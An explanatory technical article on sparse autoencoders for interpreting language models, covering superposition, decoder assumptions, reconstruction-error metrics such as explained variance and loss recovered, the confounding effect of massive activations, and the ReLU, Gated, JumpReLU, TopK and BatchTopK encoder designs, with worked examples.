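# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting neural networks: decoder design and reconstruction fidelity

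## What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It turns each snapshot of that activity into a short list of active components from a long learned catalogue, then rebuilds the snapshot from the list. Researchers hope that the components, unlike the raw numbers in the snapshot, match things a person can name, such as Korean text or a closing parenthesis. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks by breaking down their computation. Since 2023, researchers have applied it mainly to large language models.

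### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list a layer computes for one position of the input, a vector x of n numbers. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so a passage of a hundred tokens produces a hundred activations at every layer. In transformers, the usual architecture for these models, researchers can collect activations at several places. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three in Alibaba's Qwen3 models: the output of the attention sublayer, which moves information between positions; the output of the MLP sublayer, which works on each position separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both sublayers add their results.

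In some layers each entry of the vector is the output of one neuron, and the obvious way to interpret such a layer is to find what makes each neuron fire. This sometimes works, as with neurons in image models that detect curves and apparently little else, but it often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and most neurons in language models seem to be of this kind.

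### Superposition

The best-known explanation is that the network has more features to represent than it has neurons, where a feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. (This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three versions and tentatively settled on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.) A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction if it allows some overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too. If each feature is absent from most inputs, interference is rare,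 and the benefit of representing more features outweighs it.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a tiny network with two dimensions stored more of five unequally important features when those features were present less often. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

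Polysemantic neurons on their own do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a counterexample in which two features are stored along perpendicular directions, each rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another way that polysemanticity can arise without superposition. In their example, one neuron either fires or stays silent, and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each mechanism contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

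If the features were merely rotated relative to a layer's n neurons, a search for n directions would find them all. Superposition represents more than n features in n dimensions, so finding them requires a method that can return more than n directions. Older techniques such as principal component analysis return at most n.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Talk of "a direction for each feature" already assumes something about how networks store information. The linear representation hypothesis makes the assumption explicit:

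x ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

Here each gⱼ is a fixed direction for feature j, and aⱼ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Superposition works only if most of the aⱼ are zero at any one time. The features may be complicated functions of the text, but Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from feature strengths to activation is linear. One reason they give to expect this linear format is that the next layer begins with a linear map, so it can pick up a linearly stored feature in a single step.

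That reason concerns a second property, linear accessibility, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes from linear representation. Features are linearly represented when the activation is a weighted sum of their directions, and linearly accessible when a linear map can recover their strengths from the activation. The number of features that have both properties can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

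Researchers disagree about how much of a network the hypothesis covers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent only some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. A large share of the papers that invoke either version do so to justify a linear tool, such as the sparse autoencoder.

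### Encoder, decoder and loss

A standard sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z, called the code, has m entries, called latents, and m is usually many times larger than n. W_enc and W_dec are learned weight matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constant vectors called biases. The function σ sets most latents to zero. In the basic design it is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero; later designs select latents in other ways. The output x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

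Each latent owns one column of W_dec. That column is its atom, a direction dᵢ in activation space, and the m atoms together form the dictionary. Written out atom by atom, the decoder is

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Apart from the constant, the decoder's formula is that of the linear representation hypothesis, with latents in place of feature strengths and atoms in place of feature directions. A linear decoder therefore assumes the hypothesis rather than testing it. Whatever its weights, it cannot add an extra direction only when two particular latents are active together, or rotate an atom gradually as its latent grows. *PolySAE* (2026) describes this as a strong form of the hypothesis applied to decoding, and "strong" seems right. If a feature contributes to the activation in another way, the autoencoder still returns a sum of atoms, and the mismatch appears as reconstruction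 error or extra latents.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over a large collection of activations, the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is proportional to total latent activity, and λ sets its weight. Doubling the length of an atom and halving its latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues prevented this in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) by fixing the length of every atom.

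### A worked example

Take activations with two numbers and a dictionary of three atoms of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, σ is ReLU, and all biases are zero. For the activation x = (2, 0.3), the encoder first takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2d₁ = (2, 0). The reconstruction misses x by (0, 0.3), a squared error of 0.09, compared with a squared length of 4.09 for x.

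Interference appears as soon as two features are active. Suppose the network adds d₁ and d₂ at strength 1 each, so that x = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1. It activates the right two atoms, but at half their strength because each points partly away from the other, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. If all three features are equally active, the atoms cancel and x is (0, 0). Shi and colleagues note for this same arrangement that no decoder can distinguish that case from an empty input.

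Many other codes describe the earlier example, x = (2, 0.3), using the same three atoms. The table compares four of them, with λ = 0.2.

| Code z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of latents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.09 | 2 | 0.49 |
| (2.17, 0.35, 0) | (2, 0.3) | 0 | 2.52 | 0.50 |
| (3.33, 1.51, 1.16) | (2, 0.3) | 0 | 6 | 1.20 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4.09 | 0 | 4.09 |

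The one-atom code has a slightly lower loss. At λ = 0.1, the two-atom code would have the lower loss, 0.25 against 0.29. Whether the small second component counts as a feature or as error therefore depends on the λ that the experimenter chooses.

### Why the loss needs both terms

The code in the third row of the table shows what happens without the penalty. Its encoder multiplies the three directions by two-thirds and adds a bias of 2 to every latent. Since the three atoms sum to zero, the added 2s cancel in the decoder, and the autoencoder reproduces every activation of length up to 3 exactly. It has learned nothing, because nearly every latent is active on every input and the code is just the activation in different coordinates. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes the danger as memorising the training data, but this autoencoder copies its input without memorising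 any data.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this control on Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They edited its activations to change which name it predicted at the end of a sentence about two people. They needed to change fewer components with a sparse dictionary than with principal component analysis, but a dictionary trained at λ = 0 did not have this advantage.

Without the squared error, training fails as in the fourth row, because the penalty alone is smallest when every latent is zero. A lemma in *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected material, states how the squared error prevents this. If the code is always zero, the decoder can only output its bias. The best bias is the mean activation, and the loss then equals the variance of the activations. Any autoencoder with a smaller reconstruction error must be using its latents. An encoder could also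 produce sparse, varied codes by switching latents on according to an arbitrary rule, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction rules out such codes when they do not preserve the activation.

Other penalties can partly replace the decoder. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) removes it and instead penalises latents that never vary or that duplicate one another. But without a decoder, there is no reconstruction x̂ to compare with the input x, which is the most direct way to check what the code has left out.

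### From image patches to language models

The two-part loss predates its use on neural networks. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties*, wanted to explain why neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions, angles and scales. They modelled a patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns and minimised squared error plus a penalty on spreading activity over many weights. When they trained a set of 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten nature scenes, the patterns became localised, oriented edges much like those the cortical neurons respond to. The remaining error was 10% of the image variance. Principal component analysis had not produced such patterns. They also ran the algorithm on artificial images composed from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts. This form of test is still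 the cleanest available for sparse autoencoders. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered the case of more patterns than dimensions.

Olshausen and Field had no encoder, so they found the weights by solving a new optimisation problem for each image. The language-model papers of 2023 replaced that search with a single pass through W_enc and σ. Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for using a trained encoder. It can process billions of activations, and an iterative solver might find features that the network itself cannot read. The second reason is an argument about plausibility, which Shi and colleagues consider still untested.

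Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 atoms, and they studied one of 4,096 in detail. Cunningham and colleagues, who built on earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues, trained theirs on the residual streams of two Pythia models. To score a latent, they had GPT-4 write a description of it and measured how well the description predicted the latent's values on other text. Latents scored higher on average than neurons, random directions or principal components, though the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Individual scores varied widely. Among the first five latents in one dictionary, the one described as "words beginning with w" scored 0.55 and the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

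These papers established that a sparse sum of atoms can yield interpretable latents, but they left three questions that researchers have worked on since. The first is what the decoder should be allowed to express if some features are not single directions or do not simply add. The second is how much error remains under each choice at a given sparsity. The third is what anyone can conclude about the features from the size of that error, since the loss rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction. After reviewing 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that reconstruction, recovery of a known structure and preservation of the model's behaviour should be kept as separate measurements.

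## How reconstruction error is measured

Researchers measure reconstruction error either by comparing the reconstruction x̂ with the original activation x, or by replacing x with x̂ in the network and seeing how much worse the network predicts text. Both raw numbers are hard to interpret, so most papers report them relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the resulting score a good deal.

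### Squared error and explained variance

The mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over activations that the autoencoder did not see in training. It depends on the scale of the activations. If a model's activations were all ten times longer, an equally good autoencoder would have a hundred times the error. Activation scale differs between real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with the same settings on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. Their mean squared error works out at about 570 for GPT-2 and 380 for Pythia. As a share of the variation in each model's activations, however, the GPT-2 error is about half as large, 0.44% against 0.86%, because GPT-2's activations vary far more.

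That share is the unexplained variance:

unexplained variance = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is the average over activations and x̄ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the variance of the activations. Explained variance is one minus this ratio. It is 0% for a decoder that always returns x̄ and 100% for perfect reconstruction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance as its main measure because it does not depend on scale. The paper's autoencoder, trained on an image model, explained 99.78% of the variance on test images.

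Papers compute it in different ways. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, uses the formula above. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error in each coordinate as the numerator. Variance does not depend on the mean, so a reconstruction that is off by the same vector for every activation would score 100%. A trained decoder bias should remove most such offsets, so the two versions will usually agree. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) computes its score from squared correlations between x and x̂. If x̂ always lay halfway between x̄ and x, the correlation would be perfect, but the standard formula would give 25% of the variance as unexplained.

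### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which need not match how much the later layers depend on it. To test this dependence, researchers run the model on held-out text, replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ at one layer, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

They then compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. This loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The increase, or added loss, is measured in nats. An added loss of 1 nat means that the geometric mean of the correct token's probability has fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

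Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole prediction:

KL = Σ p(t) ln[p(t)/q(t)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens t, where p is the original prediction and q is the prediction after the replacement. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the replacement changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first token is the correct one, the cross-entropy does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. KL is zero only when the two predictions are identical, so it is the stricter test of whether the model still behaves as it did.

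Neither quantity follows from the squared error alone. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, compared several encoder designs on GPT-2 with 128 latents active per token. At the same squared error, some designs added more loss than others. (Some newer autoencoders also measure error on products of pairs of coordinates.)

### Loss recovered

Is an added loss of 0.2 nats large or small? The usual answer compares it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

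loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstructed) / (L_deleted − L_clean)

Most papers delete the activation by setting it to zero, including Bricken and colleagues (2023), *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. Replacing the activation with its mean usually does less damage. Suppose a model has a clean loss of 3.0, and a reconstruction raises it to 3.2.

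| Method of deletion | Loss after deletion | Damage from deletion | Added loss with reconstruction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 13.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 98% |
| Set to the mean | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 96% |

The reconstruction is the same in both rows, but the unrecovered share rises from 2% to 4%. Gao and colleagues objected to the zero baseline because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. In this example, a reconstruction that added a full nat to the loss would still score 90%. Scores are also hard to compare across models or layers, because deletion damages some more than others. Papers can avoid this problem by reporting the clean loss and the added loss.

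### Lost performance as training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed another measure, the amount of computation needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted. Researchers can estimate this amount because a model's loss falls predictably with more computation in pretraining, the main phase of training on text. If each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.2, the model in the example, whose loss is 3.2 instead of 3.0, predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

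In 2024 they trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, which they reported only in a footnote.

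The two numbers are compatible because even a large increase in compute lowers the loss only slightly, so a small added loss can cancel the benefit of most of the compute. Whether compute is the right measure of the damage depends on how much the last few hundredths of a nat matter, and for a leading model they presumably matter quite a lot. Converting added loss into compute requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. OpenAI had one for GPT-4, but few outside researchers have one for a leading model. The 10% figure describes one autoencoder on a 2023 model and is not an estimate for current models.

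### When a few directions hold most of the variance

Explained variance can also make an autoencoder's reconstruction look better than it is. Suppose 95% of the variance lies along a single direction, and the autoencoder reconstructs this direction perfectly but loses half of the remaining variance. The unexplained variance is half of 5%, so the autoencoder scores 97.5%.

More generally, let w be the share of variance along one direction. The total unexplained variance U is then a weighted average:

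U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U_rest

If a fraction w of the activations' variance lies along one direction, the overall unexplained fraction is U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U_rest, where U₁ is the unexplained fraction along that direction and U_rest is the fraction everywhere else. When U₁ is close to zero, U_rest is about U/(1 − w). With w at 95%, U_rest is about 20 times U.

Many language models have such a direction because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP layers produce them, and they cause attention heads in later layers to place much of their attention on those tokens. In the middle layers of the models that Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

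They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of ten models, at the middle layer, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had four times as many atoms as the activation had dimensions, and the encoder kept 64 latents per token. They then measured unexplained variance on 200,000 test tokens, in total and with the leading direction removed. The table shows these results for seven of the models, and the added loss on a separate sample of text.

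| Model | Variance along leading direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside leading direction | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
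| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen dictionary has the highest explained variance by a wide margin, at 99.96%, and the Gemma-2-9B dictionary has the lowest. Outside the leading direction, however, the Qwen dictionary explains the least variance of the seven, and it adds more loss than the Gemma one. The total column mostly reflects how dominant the leading direction is in each model. The autoencoders are still useful by the corrected figures. Even with the best 64 components for each token, principal component analysis left 36% of the remaining variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen.

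The model needs the leading direction, which is a reason to give it weight in the error measure, but the direction carries little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's position along this direction with its mean, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. They also trained simple classifiers on four tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story. The classifiers' average accuracy was about 86% with Qwen's full activations, the same without the leading direction, and 39% with that direction alone. An autoencoder has to restore the direction, but doing so takes only one number per token and is little evidence of how well it restores the rest. Restoring that number probably also inflates loss recovered, because the baseline for that metric deletes the whole activation, including this direction.

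### Many dictionaries with the same error

Delisle and Tan also proved that a dominant direction leaves the choice of atoms open. Let v be a direction of length 1, and suppose that the activation is simply x = a·v. A single atom pointing along v can rebuild it. So can two atoms that lean away from v by an angle θ on opposite sides:

d₁ = cos θ·v + sin θ·u and d₂ = cos θ·v − sin θ·u

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. If both latents equal a/(2 cos θ), their components along u cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. Two more atoms pointing the opposite way handle negative values of a. The error is zero for every θ between 0 and 90 degrees, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly. Replacing u with a direction perpendicular to both u and v gives another perfect dictionary, and when θ is close to 90 degrees, its atoms are almost perpendicular to those of the first.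 The proof requires at least three dimensions, four atoms and two active latents, which every practical autoencoder has.

With a = 10 and θ = 60 degrees, each latent equals 10. Removing one of the two leaves a squared error of 100, the same as removing both. Three-quarters of that error lies along u, where the original activation had no component. A latent can therefore look very important in a deletion test only because it was cancelling the other latent's contribution along u.

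Something like this happens in trained dictionaries. Each had 38 to 106 atoms partly aligned with the leading direction, about 1% of those in use. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero, then looked for counterparts to the top 50 in a dictionary trained from a different random start. In the five most affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

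The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to add an L1 penalty on total latent activity, since this is 20 for the slanted pair but only 10 for a single aligned atom. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised the share of top latents with a counterpart from 6% to 95%, while the unexplained variance outside the leading direction stayed at 13.9%. The two kinds of dictionary could not be told apart by reconstruction error, which raises the question of whether low error identifies features at all.

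Delisle and Tan's fix is to subtract the leading direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In Qwen, this cut the unexplained variance outside that direction from 33.0% to 21.8% and the added loss by 44%. In the other models, it cut that variance by only a relative 1% to 5%. Part of the gain came from freeing latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the ordinary autoencoders for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B had atoms partly aligned with the leading direction.

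The same problem appears in a vision model and in publicly released dictionaries for language models. In DINOv2, a vision model, an autoencoder left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside the leading direction. The typical ratio of unexplained variance outside the leading direction to total unexplained variance, both as percentages, was about 99 for Qwen Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and close to 1 for several other released dictionaries. Preprocessing explains much of this spread. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries rescale every activation to a standard length, which shrinks the massive ones. For the same dictionary, the ratio was 1.03 after rescaling and 10.9 on the original activations. With Qwen Scope, leaving out the longest 0.8% of activations lowered the ratio to about 1.03. A percentage of explained variance therefore means little unless the paper also states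 which tokens it covers and how their activations were scaled.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of two autoencoder designs needs to hold several things equal, most obviously the number of active latents, since more of them almost always means less error. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs, the unexplained variance outside the leading direction was 18.3% with 32 active latents, 14.9% with 64 and 11.3% with 128. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing designs at several values of L0 (the average number of active latents) between 20 and 200. In their tests, the designs differed clearly in loss recovered when L0 was below 100, but most were about equal between 100 and 500.

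Dictionary size matters for the same reason. Halving the GPT-2 dictionary raised the figure from 14.9% to 17.6%, and doubling it lowered the figure to 13.1%. Gao and colleagues point out that a larger dictionary is a looser constraint, so its lower error doesn't show that the method is better. An infinitely large dictionary could give every activation its own atom and reconstruct everything with one active latent, without revealing any structure. A larger dictionary also takes more compute to train on the same data. When comparing methods, researchers can match either dictionary size or training compute, and should say which they matched.

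The third condition is that the autoencoders are tested on the same held-out data, with the same rules about which tokens to skip. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the leading direction's share of variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen the share stayed at 99.7%. Karvonen and colleagues skip the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some autoencoders were not trained on them. They also trained all their autoencoders on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

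Small differences in scores also call for repeated runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) re-ran SAEBench's quality tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Scores on several tests varied more than researchers had assumed.

Counting active latents can be less simple than it sounds. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the standard design so that latents carry over from one token to the next. At each token the encoder activates about 20 latents. The autoencoder then updates a running average for each latent:

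new state = λ × old state + (1 − λ) × current value

Training sets a separate λ for each latent, and the decoder uses the states instead of the current values. Luo and colleagues compared this design with standard autoencoders that had the same dictionary size (16,384), nominal limit of 20 active latents and number of training tokens (500 million). The explained variance was about equal. But old values fade slowly, so on average about 475 states were non-zero at each token in Pythia-160M and 560 in Gemma-2-2B, which means the new decoder used more than twenty times as many non-zero values as the standard ones.

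They therefore repeated the measurement, keeping only the largest entries at each token and setting the rest to zero. The table shows the explained variance of the persistent design and of BatchTopK, the strongest standard design.

| Entries the decoder reads | Pythia, persistent | Pythia, standard | Gemma, persistent | Gemma, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
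| 40 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| All | 93.3% | 93.1% | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that their design reconstructs as well as standard autoencoders when the decoders read the same number of entries. That is roughly right at 40 entries. At 20, their design falls behind BatchTopK by 0.8 points on Pythia and 2.8 on Gemma, though it stays within the range of the other designs they tested. Limiting the entries made a much larger difference for Temporal Feature Analysis, an earlier method that predicts part of each activation from previous tokens. Its explained variance on Pythia dropped from 91.3% to 23.8% when its decoder could read only 20.

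Even this test does not make the budgets exactly equal. It slightly disadvantages the persistent design, which was trained with all its states available and lost most of them only at evaluation. But each of the 20 remaining states can hold information from many earlier tokens, which a standard latent has to recover from the current activation alone.

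## How the encoder selects latents

Most of the well-known improvements in reconstruction since 2023 kept the linear decoder and changed the encoder and how researchers train it. The encoder decides which latents are active and how large each one is.

### Shrinkage

The original design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, has a flaw that already appears with a single latent. Suppose the activation is one number x, the atom is 1, and training minimises

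(x − z)² + λ|z|.

For positive z, the derivative of the loss is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero at z = x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, the best z is zero. With x = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at z = 0.9, where it is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. The loss at the correct value, z = 1, is 0.2, so minimizing the loss makes the latent 10% too small.

This effect is called shrinkage. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose the largest fraction of their value. At x = 0.2, the best latent value is 0.1, half the correct value. Shrinkage does not make the latents any sparser, since the same latent is active either way.

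Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage with the ratio

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x].

γ equals 1 when no rescaling of the reconstructions would reduce the error. In the example, it is 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. For ReLU autoencoders, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to correct the shrinkage after training by freezing a ReLU autoencoder and learning a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap between the autoencoder and their own design remained. Gao and colleagues found something similar when they kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and re-optimised only the values. The L1 penalty therefore seems to harm the learned directions as well as the sizes of the latents.

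Another weakness of ReLU is that the same bias affects both whether a latent is active and how strongly. A latent's pre-activation is the number the encoder computes for it before applying σ. Suppose this is 2 when the feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent, because of interference from other features. ReLU keeps the 0.3, which is a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false positive but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. The 2024 designs all solve this by setting small pre-activations to zero without reducing large ones.

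### Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK

The Gated autoencoder computes two pre-activations for each latent, one to decide whether it is active and one to set its size:

z = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] · ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor, the gate, is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Both factors use the same encoder directions and differ only in scale and bias, so the design adds two numbers per latent. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate's pre-activation, so it doesn't shrink the magnitudes. Because a step from 0 to 1 provides no gradient for training, Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a second reconstruction, made from the gate's pre-activations with a frozen copy of the decoder.

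Each training step takes about 50% more compute for a Gated autoencoder than for a ReLU one, so the comparison gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents. The Gated ones still recovered more loss at equal L0 at every site tested in a one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, and at nearly every site in Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed only half as many active latents to recover the same loss. Their γ was about 1. Human raters who did not know which design a latent came from found the two kinds similarly interpretable.

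With shared directions, the Gated encoder is mathematically the same as a simpler one, JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(π) = π if π > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here π is the pre-activation and θ is a learned threshold, separate for each latent. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained this form directly and replaced the L1 penalty with λ times the number of active latents. In the one-number example, the loss becomes (x − z)², plus λ if z is not zero. This loss is lowest when z = x if x² > λ, and z = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.45, so x = 1 stays at 1.

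The difficulty is learning θ. For any single activation, a tiny change in the threshold almost never switches a latent on or off, so the loss is flat and gives no direction for improvement. The average loss over many activations is not flat, and its derivative is

(E[I | π = θ] − λ) · p(θ),

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold and I is 2θ times the dot product of the latent's atom with the residual error. The expected value of I is the extra error from dropping a latent that is right at the threshold. If this is less than λ, the threshold should rise; if it is more, it should fall. Training estimates the derivative from the few pre-activations that land in a narrow window around θ. The encoder and decoder weights learn from the squared error alone.

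On Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms, JumpReLU added less loss than Gated at equal L0 and matched or slightly beat TopK. It also trains faster than either. However, JumpReLU and TopK produce more latents than Gated that are active on over 10% of tokens. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

TopK has no penalty at all. Gao and colleagues, adapting a 2013 method by Makhzani and Frey, kept the k largest pre-activations for each token and set the rest to zero:

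z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

TopK's loss contains only the squared error, and the experimenter sets L0 directly instead of searching for the right λ. On GPT-2, with 32,768 latents, TopK had less error than ReLU at equal L0 and about the same error as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU grew with dictionary size. When Gao and colleagues re-optimised the values of the active latents, the values rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones, as expected if TopK has no shrinkage.

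The weak point of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is. BatchTopK, introduced by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda in 2024, shares the budget across a batch: for B tokens, it keeps the B·k largest pre-activations overall. Take two tokens with k = 2 and perpendicular atoms:

| Token | Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
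| B | 2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 0.3 | 2 |

TopK and BatchTopK both keep four values, but the squares of the discarded values add up to 9.09 for TopK and 0.18 for BatchTopK. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK, and about as well as JumpReLU.

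All four designs pass large pre-activations through and block small ones. They differ mainly in what sets the cut-off.

| Design | A latent is active if its pre-activation is | What keeps the code sparse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | above zero | L1 penalty on the latents |
| Gated | above the latent's own threshold | L1 penalty on the gate |
| JumpReLU | above the latent's own threshold | penalty on the number of active latents |
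| TopK | among the k largest for that token | k |
| BatchTopK | among the B·k largest in the batch | k, on average |

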